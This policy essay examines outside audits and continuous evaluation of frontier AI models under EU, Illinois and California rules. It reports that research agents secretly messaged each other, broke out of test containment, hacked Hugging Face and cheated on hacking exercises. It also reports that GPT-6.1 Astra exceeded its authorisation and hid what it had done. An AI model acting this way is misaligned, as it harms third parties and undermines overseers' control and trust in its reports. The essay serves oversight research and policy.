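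The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already passed a full assessment, because a second team would probably learn little from it. A new model that outperforms all its predecessors shouldn't be exempt.

A company could abuse the exemption because it runs the quick benchmarks itself. It could choose ones on which the reference model already scored close to the maximum, leaving the new model no room to do visibly better, or put little effort into getting the new model's best performance. The reference model may also never have had an outside review, because any model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 qualifies if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This last loophole is becoming less useful, since few new frontier models are as weak as those of mid-2025.

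A company could abuse the exemption more subtly by approving each model based on its similarity to the last, so that a series of negligible differences added up to a large one. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring newer reference models to have undergone the full assessment. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The exempted model can presumably stay on sale in the meantime.

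The other exemption applies if the company looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. It must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code doesn't say what the company must offer them. A developer that wanted to avoid outside tests could offer a low fee, impossible dates and a contract that bars the evaluator from publishing anything, then go ahead without the tests when nobody accepted.

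The company would still have to take the "potential additional uncertainty" into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If it took this seriously, it would probably treat a 57 as over the limit, because the outside experts who might have reached 62 never took part. But the company decides how much the uncertainty counts. Publishing the terms of every failed search would make this exemption much harder to abuse, since any evaluator who had turned down the job could explain why.

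Even with these gaps, making outside experts the default has an important advantage over leaving the choice to developers, because a developer that doesn't use them has to give a reason that the European Commission can check.

### On a fixed schedule

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan. It became law despite what Levi and colleagues call the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws.

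The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as in California and New York, and they count later fine-tuning and the revenue of affiliated companies.

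Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, although the field hasn't yet agreed on any for AI safety. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The Act has no cooling-off period for people who move between the company and the auditor.

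The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality.

The auditor's report must describe whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has named senior people to carry out its duties and given them the power to do so. This assessment comes closer than anything in the California or New York laws to an outside check on whether a risk owner has real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

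Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a slow audit delays publication.

A company that skips the audit faces the same fines as in New York, at most $1 million for a first violation. Only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that goes beyond a basic review costs $1 million or more, so the first fine could be cheaper than the audit. A basic review costs less than the maximum fine, and most companies would presumably buy one rather than openly break the law.

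#### What a compliance audit leaves out

In our example, the Illinois auditor would check that the company's framework sets a limit, that the company ran its biology test and published a summary of the result, and that somebody with authority was in charge. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, or to ask whether 60 is a sensible limit or whether the questions are too easy. If the framework promises outside testing "where appropriate", the auditor can confirm that the company did the outside testing it considered appropriate.

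The audit is also limited to one section of the Act, which deals with the framework, public reports on new models, assessments of internal use and truthful statements, although Latham & Watkins and Cooley describe it as covering compliance with the Act. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in a different section. Strangely, the Act sets a wider standard for any federal rule that might replace it, since Illinois can accept compliance with a federal rule only if that rule requires independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting.

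A yearly audit will miss new models for months at a time. However, the developer can't avoid a scheduled audit by deciding that nothing important has happened, and an auditor who returns every year can check whether the developer fixed last year's problems.

### On a trigger

A trigger brings outsiders in when there is a particular reason to want them. Five kinds seem useful.

The most common idea is to bring in outside experts when a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic generally aims for outside review, but once its models can automate AI research, it plans to have at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" outside party review its risk reports. It would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly have much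 to do with automated research. This is very late for outside review to become a firm plan, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

The test score that triggers outside review should usually be lower than the score that requires added safeguards. If a company must add safeguards when a model scores 60, outside review might begin at 50. The company would then gain little by stopping its tests at 57, because outside experts would already be checking whether the model can score above 60. A model may also reach the threshold long before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the framework's highest capability level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

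A serious incident is a good reason for outside review because the company investigating it has an interest in finding a minor cause. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been an obvious occasion for such a review. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

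Whether a trigger catches such an event depends on how it defines an incident. Under the Illinois Act, a "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A company's lawyers could plausibly argue that the Hugging Face break-in doesn't qualify. The EU Code's reporting rules use a broader definition that covers serious cybersecurity breaches in general, so a trigger based on it would be much harder to dispute.

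A material change to a model or its safeguards can make an earlier review irrelevant. Cooley notes that Vietnam's AI law requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. A developer could avoid such a rule by making a series of small changes, none significant on its own. To prevent this, the rule should measure changes from the last version outsiders reviewed, rather than the last one released. It should also list some changes that always count as significant, such as removing a filter or connecting the model to email.

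Disagreement among staff shows that the evidence can be read in more than one way, so it could be grounds for an outside review. At OpenAI, for instance, a review could start automatically whenever leadership rejects a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request a review, but it has to decide to do so. An automatic trigger could lead managers to press staff not to put objections in writing. It could also let a single stubborn employee hold up every launch, though limiting the review to the disputed question would keep most delays short.

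Of the reasons to bring in outside experts, a gap in the company's own expertise is the hardest to notice, because a company without a virologist may not know what a virologist would ask. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that outsiders are especially helpful in specialised or classified areas. Before testing begins, a company could list the expertise each risk requires, and then have to bring in outside experts for any field where it has no qualified staff.

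All five triggers are weakened by the fact that the developer usually learns of the event first and can decide that it didn't count. In our earlier example, the clerk's report of strange jobs on the servers went into the billing queue, so it would not have triggered anything. A yearly auditor could partly correct for this by searching the company's records for events that should have led to a review. Outsiders could also examine every substantially more capable model before release by default, with triggers covering the months in between. This combination would cost more than any single rule, but each part would catch some of what the others miss.

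### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can show when outside review makes sense. It is worth doing if:

chance of a serious flaw × chance that outsiders find it and the company fixes it × harm avoided > fees + cost of delay

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The "flaw" is one that the company's own tests have missed.

| Case | Chance of flaw | Chance of finding and fixing it | Harm avoided | Expected benefit | Fees and delay | Worth it? |
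|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, two-week delay | 1% | 40% | $2 billion | $8 million | $5.5 million | Yes |
| Minor update | 0.1% | 40% | $2 billion | $0.8 million | $5.5 million | No |
| Outsiders arrive two days before launch | 1% | 2% | $2 billion | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Outsiders start during training, no delay | 1% | 40% | $2 billion | $8 million | $0.5 million | Yes, easily |
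| New model, company counts only a tenth of the harm | 1% | 40% | $0.2 billion | $0.8 million | $5.5 million | No |

In the first case, the fee is $0.5 million and the delay costs the company $5 million in sales. The minor update is a tenth as likely to hide a new flaw, so the same review isn't worth it. The EU's exemption for similarly safe models follows roughly this logic. In the third case, the outsiders cause no delay but have almost no chance of finding anything in time. The fourth case is the best of the five because the outsiders do their work while the model is still in training.

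The last case differs from the first only in that the company expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, while other people bear the rest. The review is still worth $8 million to society, but it is worth only $0.8 million to the company, so the company declines. With these numbers, it would bring in the outsiders only if it expected to bear at least 69 percent of the harm. In general, a company that bears a tenth of the harm will skip any review whose benefit to society is less than ten times the cost to the company.

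The costs push the company in the same direction. If customers can't buy the new model for two weeks and buy a competitor's instead, the company loses $5 million but society loses much less. Cooley also warns that an audit report may show regulators where a company has failed and give its opponents evidence to use in court. These risks grow with the number of problems the outsiders find, so the company's lawyers may object most to the reviews that would most benefit the public. But Cooley also lists some benefits to the company, such as greater confidence among customers and investors.

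The calculation leaves out false alarms, in which outsiders delay a safe model, and the possibility that staff test more carefully when they know somebody will check. But the biggest difficulty is that nobody knows the chance of a serious flaw. If the possible harm is $200 billion instead of $2 billion, review pays for itself even when that chance is one in ten thousand, and no available test can distinguish that from zero. The formula is therefore better for deciding which models outsiders should examine first than for showing that a particular model needs no review.

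### Delay, leaks and the shortage of evaluators

Delay is the most common objection, and it can be a serious one. If a company waited 20 business days for replies to a public call and then gave the evaluators 20 more to work, eight weeks would pass, about half the usual time between major models. But most of the delay comes from calling evaluators late. The company can issue the call while it is still training the model, and the evaluators can prepare their tests before the final version exists. An urgent repair to a safeguard shouldn't have to wait for anyone, and outsiders can examine the change afterwards.

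Every outsider with access could leak a trade secret, a dangerous result or a copy of the model. To limit this risk, Illinois lets companies keep auditors on their premises and restrict their notes, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise provides for a secure on-site environment. Such measures are reasonable for the model itself but harder to justify for test results, because an auditor who can't take proper notes can't easily defend a critical finding later.

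Some secrecy after a review is reasonable too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor reveals it. Software companies commonly ask the same of people who find security holes. The period needs a firm end date, because otherwise the company can keep a bad result secret by never finishing the repair.

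The shortage of evaluators is the strongest of the three objections. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to limit the pool of evaluators significantly at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have never done an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build that expertise.

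A rough estimate suggests that the shortage is manageable for model testing. If six developers each release a major model every 110 days, they will release about 20 models a year. The EU Code lists four risks that companies must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testing every model for all four would take 80 evaluations. At four weeks each, that is 320 weeks of work, or about seven teams working full-time. OpenAI alone has signed up four groups for its pilot. The real number of teams needed might be two or three times higher, because the estimate leaves out preparation and repeat visits, and hacking experts can't replace experts on biological viruses.

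Guaranteed demand for evaluators would also encourage more people to train for the work. A discretionary rule can't do this, because people can't build a business on clients who may never hire them. Until there are enough good evaluators, developers and regulators will have to choose which models they evaluate first. The first teams should go to models that are close to a threshold or have just been involved in an incident, and they should start early enough to change the tests. Minor updates can wait for the yearly audit.

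## What a single review before release can and cannot show

A pre-release review runs one set of tests on one version of the model, closes on one date and ends in one yes-or-no decision. In our running example, the company might take the copy of the model it saved on 1 March, with the filters and tools that customers will get, run the biology test and a dozen others, stop on 20 March and decide whether to launch. A "yes" then rests on the narrow finding that this copy, set up this way, stayed under the limits on these tests when these people ran them. The company usually wants to conclude that the model will be safe enough to have around for the next year, which the review alone can't establish.

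The review comes at a good time to refuse a release. Before launch, the company can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or delete the model without taking anything away from customers. After launch, customers have built products on the model, and withdrawing it breaks those products. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them at all. Anyone can also check that a refusal before launch took effect, because the model doesn't go on sale.

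### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

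GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that testers found it went beyond its assigned tasks without asking, including by using outside services, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). These faults are worse in an agent, a model that uses tools and carries out steps on a computer by itself, than in a chatbot. A user who can't trust an agent's account of its work may not find out what it did until something goes wrong.

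The decision is good evidence that a review before release can withstand commercial pressure, since OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day. A review can also lead to a limited release. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had delayed the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for more testing and stronger safeguards, then released it with limits because of its hacking ability.

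The decision is weaker evidence about whether the review is well placed. OpenAI ran the tests and set the passing standard, and "didn't quite meet" gives outsiders no figure to check. The decision also concerned the October launch. Refusing to sell a model doesn't by itself stop the company's own staff from using it, and Jain told reporters that development had to be safe inside the company too, which OpenAI had learned two months earlier.

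### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with research models that OpenAI never meant to sell. In May and June, the company trained several of them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It then tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a product needs. To measure the models' full ability, it ran these tests with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. One research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already launched, played a smaller part.

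Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The source for the 27 June alert is Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an account of OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What the models did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a message for other agents on a shared internal service | Nothing yet |
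| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of the messages and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity knocked the service out | Security staff opened an incident, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
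| 8–12 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing yet |
| 13–19 July | Agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems | On 19 July an alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported at the time, in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, that the models were trying to cheat on the test. The test included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, so they looked for answers elsewhere. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

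Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its models were responsible and announced this the next day.

In response, OpenAI locked the research model away. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI now requires all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored by software that reads the model's written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause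 the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behaviour.

A release review would not have prevented any of this, because the main model was not up for release. OpenAI (2026) called it an internal research prototype. Even a careful review of the models OpenAI planned to sell would not have covered it.

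But an earlier review might not have been enough either. At least seven weeks passed between the first sighting by OpenAI's staff and the decision to stop the tests. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The company had the evidence, but it hadn't reached anyone who understood it and could act. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after learning what had happened.

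In this incident, OpenAI was running the kind of evaluation that a responsible release decision depends on, and that evaluation caused the harm. A developer that tests dangerous abilities more often without better containment will take this risk more often.

### Why one review is not enough

The argument against relying on a single review has four premises:

- A finding concerns the system as the testers set it up.
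- The system in use later has other tools, users and safeguards.
- A model can do harm inside the company before any release.
- Methods for drawing out a model's abilities improve, so an old negative result loses weight.

The points about setup and later changes together form one argument, and the other two points are each a separate argument. Anyone defending the single review therefore has to answer all three.

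#### The system as tested

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model tries to compromise the computers around it while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI made this measurement itself, the result favors its own product, and "can" suggests a best case. But even if the true drop were only tenfold, two teams could correctly reach opposite conclusions, one calling the customer version well behaved and the other calling the research version dangerous. A reader of either report would need to know which setup the team had tested.

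#### What changes afterwards

Companies keep changing their safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI first launched a model that it treated as highly capable at hacking, and it strengthened its protections against such misuse with each launch through the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. A finding about February's filters is a poor guide to September's, even though these changes were improvements. A company can also loosen a filter, and the old finding wouldn't reveal that.

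Users are harder to anticipate. A safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the risk of persuasion and manipulation is difficult to evaluate before deployment. One likely reason is that testers who expect manipulation react differently from customers who don't, and an afternoon of testing shows little about the effects of months of conversation.

The July agents acquired tools that nobody had given them. OpenAI had set them separate tasks and meant them to work apart, but once they could leave each other messages, they divided up the work, shared discoveries and pooled their computing power. OpenAI believes this took their abilities well beyond those of any single agent. An evaluator who had tested one agent at a time would have measured weaker abilities than those Hugging Face faced.

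#### Harm before release

In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before deployment, Axios reports. Yet *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before deployment through an external connection. These evaluators see how a model answers but very little of how it behaves on the developer's own machines.

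These cases show that harm can come before release, which is all the premise requires. They all happened during tests, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, so they may overstate the danger when an engineer uses an unreleased model to write code.

#### Old negative results

A negative result is worth only as much as the test's ability to find the danger. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and *d* the chance that the test reveals the ability if it is there. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that the ability is present despite a negative result is:

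*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

In an invented case, *p* is 10 percent and the company believes that *d* is 80 percent, so a negative result leaves a risk of about 2.2 percent. A year later, researchers find better ways of prompting such models and learn that the old test would have caught only 40 percent of dangerous ones. The same result for the same model now leaves a risk of about 6.3 percent, nearly three times as much.

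Evidence from 2026 suggests that answers do shift in this way, though it is less direct than the evidence for the other premises. On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its Astra model, and it expanded its testing as a result (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 1 September the company was saying the model met the critical threshold. The extra tests may have settled the question, or OpenAI may have chosen to be cautious.

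What a review finds also depends on how much computing power it uses. OpenAI found that agents using an enormous amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the July incident, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. A test that used less computing power and cut these agents off early could have missed this. Reviewers can also learn more from old records by using better methods. When OpenAI re-examined its training records with newer monitoring methods, it found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had been rising during a training run that contributed to the research model.

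Scores can also mislead in the other direction. OpenAI's grading software checked whether an agent had the right answer to an exercise, but not how it got that answer. Most of the agents involved had already got the right answer by cheating, so anyone who read only the scores could have thought they had solved the exercise legitimately.

### The case for a single gate

Defenders of the single review can argue that most updates change little, so a full review of each small revision would mostly confirm the previous review. They are probably right about most updates, and the EU Code's exemption for models similar to one that has already passed is based on the same idea. The argument matters in practice because releases can be frequent. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September 2026 alone.

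GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to know which updates are small. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but weeks later the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short in that respect. Its version number suggested a minor revision, though OpenAI was expecting a major gain in independent work. The case shows why a developer shouldn't assume that a good quality carries over to the next version, even though this update wasn't trivial. One case can't show how often this happens, and for updates that really are small, the objection does weaken the premise about later changes. It doesn't affect the premise about harm before release, or the fact that old negative results lose weight even if nobody changes the model.

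Another objection is that repeated review divides a safety team's attention. Suppose a team has 240 working days each quarter, and finding a certain flaw takes 60 days of concentrated effort. A single 240-day review would find it, but twelve 20-day reviews would all miss it, leaving the company with twelve clean reports. People who face constant checks may also start approving things without looking closely. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June may have done something like this, although nothing published suggests that they had too many alerts. Charnock and colleagues, who favour continuous outside assessment, accept that it takes time and may slow or displace other work.

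This is a serious objection to repeating the same full review. It does not refute any of the four premises, because a finding can be out of date even if nobody has time to renew it. The objection supports keeping one deep review and making later ones narrower, each aimed at whatever has changed.

The best argument for a review before release is that it is easier to enforce. A launch has a public date, so a regulator can ask for the test results, check whether the tests came first, and punish the company if they didn't. Internal use has no comparable date, since a model may pass from three researchers to three hundred engineers over several weeks. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has undergone appropriate safety tests before they allow its deployment, and a review before release is a natural point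 for them to require evidence of those tests.

A review at release is easy to enforce, which is a good reason to keep it, but that doesn't contradict any of the premises. The review still doesn't cover models that are never released. It could even increase the risk slightly if a developer avoids a difficult review by keeping a risky model in-house, where it can still speed up the company's research.

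A company can also make a yes-or-no decision earlier, during training. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a requirement would have applied to the research model behind the July break-in. Outsiders would find compliance harder to check than with a review before release, because they can't see a training run start. Regulators would have to rely on the developer to report it, as the European Commission already does under the EU's notification rule.

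## How continuous evaluation works

A decision made during training would go out of date as easily as one made at release, so somebody has to keep checking whether old findings still hold and be able to act when they don't. Continuous evaluation is assessment that runs from training through internal use and release, repeats on a schedule and after specified events, and can reopen earlier decisions. Older industries already do something similar. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards include monitoring, review and record-keeping alongside the main stages of the process.

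### Four meanings of "continuous"

People use the word for four different arrangements, and a developer can have one without the others:

- Frequent tests: the company runs its biology test every night instead of once a year.
- Coverage of a model's whole life: the company assesses the model during training, while staff use it and after release, though perhaps only once at each stage.
- Standing access: outside evaluators can examine the model and the company's records at any time, without negotiating a new visit.
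- Standing authority: somebody can reopen a decision at any time, and can restrict, pause or withdraw a model that has already passed.

Evaluating a model throughout its life has become more important. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Companies' written rules don't always cover this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under EU and Californian law, applies to released models. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it.

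Standing access lets outsiders see more, but they can only watch unless somebody has to respond to what they find. Charnock and colleagues therefore want clear procedures for escalating findings. They also want continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

Some boards have authority over releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, according to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays. Reopening the decision after a release is harder than delaying the release beforehand, because customers already have the model and executives have to admit that they may have been wrong.

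Frequent testing shouldn't be called continuous evaluation if nobody has the authority to reopen the release decision when the results change. Suppose the nightly biology score rises from 57 to 64 in June, above the limit of 60. The safety team sees the result, but nobody may reopen the decision before the yearly review in March. By then the company will have tested its model hundreds of times but judged only once whether the risk is acceptable.

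Evaluation results can matter even if nobody at the company has formal authority to act on them. An employee can take them to a regulator, and a court can later use them as evidence of what executives knew. But the regulator and the court can act on the results only because they have the authority that nobody at the company was given. The frequency of results matters too, because a board that can recall a model at any time but sees test results once a year will usually learn of problems too late.

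| | Pre-release review | Continuous evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version, set up as customers will get it | Every version in use, with its current tools, safeguards and users |
| Timing | Once, shortly before release | From training to withdrawal, on a schedule and at triggers |
| Evidence | Test results up to a closing date | Repeated tests, logs, incidents and new research |
| Decision-maker | Company leadership, at launch | A named person or body that can act between launches |
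| Consequence of a bad result | Delay, more safeguards or no release | The same before release; restriction, pause or withdrawal afterwards |

### One model, from baseline to record

The process starts with a baseline, a full assessment to compare later results with. Our developer tests the copy of the model it saved on 1 March, with the filters and tools that customers will get. The model scores 57 on the biology test, and the filters stop 98 percent of the testers' attempts to get dangerous answers. The developer approves the release.

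That approval rests on assumptions. The company writes them down as validity conditions, so that everyone knows which changes would make the finding lapse. A useful condition is one that somebody can check:

- The model on sale is identical to the copy of 1 March.
- The model has no tools except a calculator and a web browser.
- The filters still stop at least 95 percent of a standard set of attacks.
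- No new prompting method raises the scores of similar models by three points or more.

Software can check the model file and the filters every night. Checking for new prompting methods means reading research, so a person has to do it, perhaps once a month.

In June the company wants to connect the model to a service that searches scientific papers. This would break the condition on tools, so it triggers a lighter test with 60 of the 300 biology questions. The model scores 62 percent. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the company can't conclude that the model has crossed the limit. It can conclude that it should stop relying on the 57. (Even the full 300 questions leave a margin of between five and six points, which is a good reason to distrust a 57 in the first place.)

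A full reassessment follows. Testers run all the questions with the search service connected and the best prompts they know, and people try again to get past the filters. The testers can reuse the parts of the March assessment that the change doesn't affect. The score is 63. The person with authority over the release must decide whether to leave the search service off, or add safeguards and test again. Customers lose nothing either way, because the company tested the change before making it. If the nightly tests had found the same rise in a model already on sale, the options would have been tighter filters, access for vetted users only, a return to an older version, or withdrawal.

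Finally, the company records both scores, the exact version and setup, who decided what, and why. If it connects the service, this assessment becomes the new baseline, with new validity conditions.

The list of conditions is the weak point, because nobody checks assumptions that are missing from it. For instance, a list of the tools that OpenAI gave its July agents would not have included the shared service they used to leave each other messages. A full reassessment is therefore worth repeating even when every recorded condition still holds, partly to look for conditions that the list omits.

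### What to check, and how often

Brundage and colleagues would base the frequency of each check on how fast its subject changes. Governance, safety culture, security and the rules for approving releases change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough. Training runs, releases, further training of a finished model and incidents can each trigger a review of whether the company used the controls it had promised and made sensible decisions about risk. Settings, the model's behaviour towards customers and the ways people use it can change from day to day, so software has to monitor them and raise an alert when they depart from what the auditor approved. A severe or poorly understood risk may justify more frequent checks than the speed of change alone would suggest.

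They also want an auditor's finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. A certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model, and define which changes are material. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed it. A simpler version is a certificate with an expiry date. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

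The main advantage of this arrangement is that it shifts the burden of proof to the company. A lapsed finding has no force until the company renews it, even if nobody has shown that it was wrong. However, a lapsed certificate takes a model off sale only if a law, a contract or the company's own rules require a valid one.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed which changes to an AI model are material. Financial auditors can express materiality as a sum of money, but there is no such unit for a model's abilities. One workable approach is to compare the change with the margin of safety. A model that scores 57 against a limit of 60 needs a new test after almost any change, while one that scores 20 could go through several updates before it needed one.

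The limits can go out of date too. eWeek reported that OpenAI considers its original safety framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. A model could meet every condition in an outdated framework and still be dangerous.

### The EU Code's continuing duties

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice contains most of this mechanism. Companies that sign the Code must assess risks throughout a model's life. In their frameworks, they set trigger points for lighter tests. These points can be based on time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and what tools it has. The tests can be automatic and needn't meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation.

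After release, signatories must monitor what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

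New information can oblige a company to reconsider its decision to release a model. Each signatory of the Code sends the EU's AI Office a model report, in which it argues that the model's risks are acceptable and lists the conditions under which that argument would fail. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the argument. The Code's examples include new tools, new uses, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and better testing methods. If a university laboratory discovers a more effective prompting method, a company could therefore have to reassess a model it hasn't changed.

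If the company plans to change the model, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities and tools haven't changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe. Major models appear about every 110 days, so a company will often have replaced its best model before the first six-month update is due, and the duty to respond to events will probably matter more than the schedule.

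If the company finds that a risk has become unacceptable, it must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Code therefore requires somebody to have standing authority to do this. But the company initially decides whether its own argument still holds, and it has an obvious reason to find that nothing material has happened.

### California's summaries of internal risk

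California's SB 53 imposes a narrower continuing duty. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer gives the office in writing. The duty doesn't depend on a release, so it can apply to a research model the company never intends to sell.

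However, this is only a duty to report, and a fairly light one. The state receives a summary rather than the assessment itself, and because the duty covers "any assessment" a company makes, one that makes few assessments has little to report. The Act exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily check them. It also does not let the office stop a company from using a model. These limits make more sense given the law's purpose, which Singer and colleagues describe as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Quarterly summaries from several companies could show whether models were getting around their safeguards more often, and legislators could respond, though probably too late to affect those models.

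### How OpenAI moves a model from research to release

OpenAI set out its own system in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. A model can enter the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back the release. Its Safety Advisory Group can check the decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

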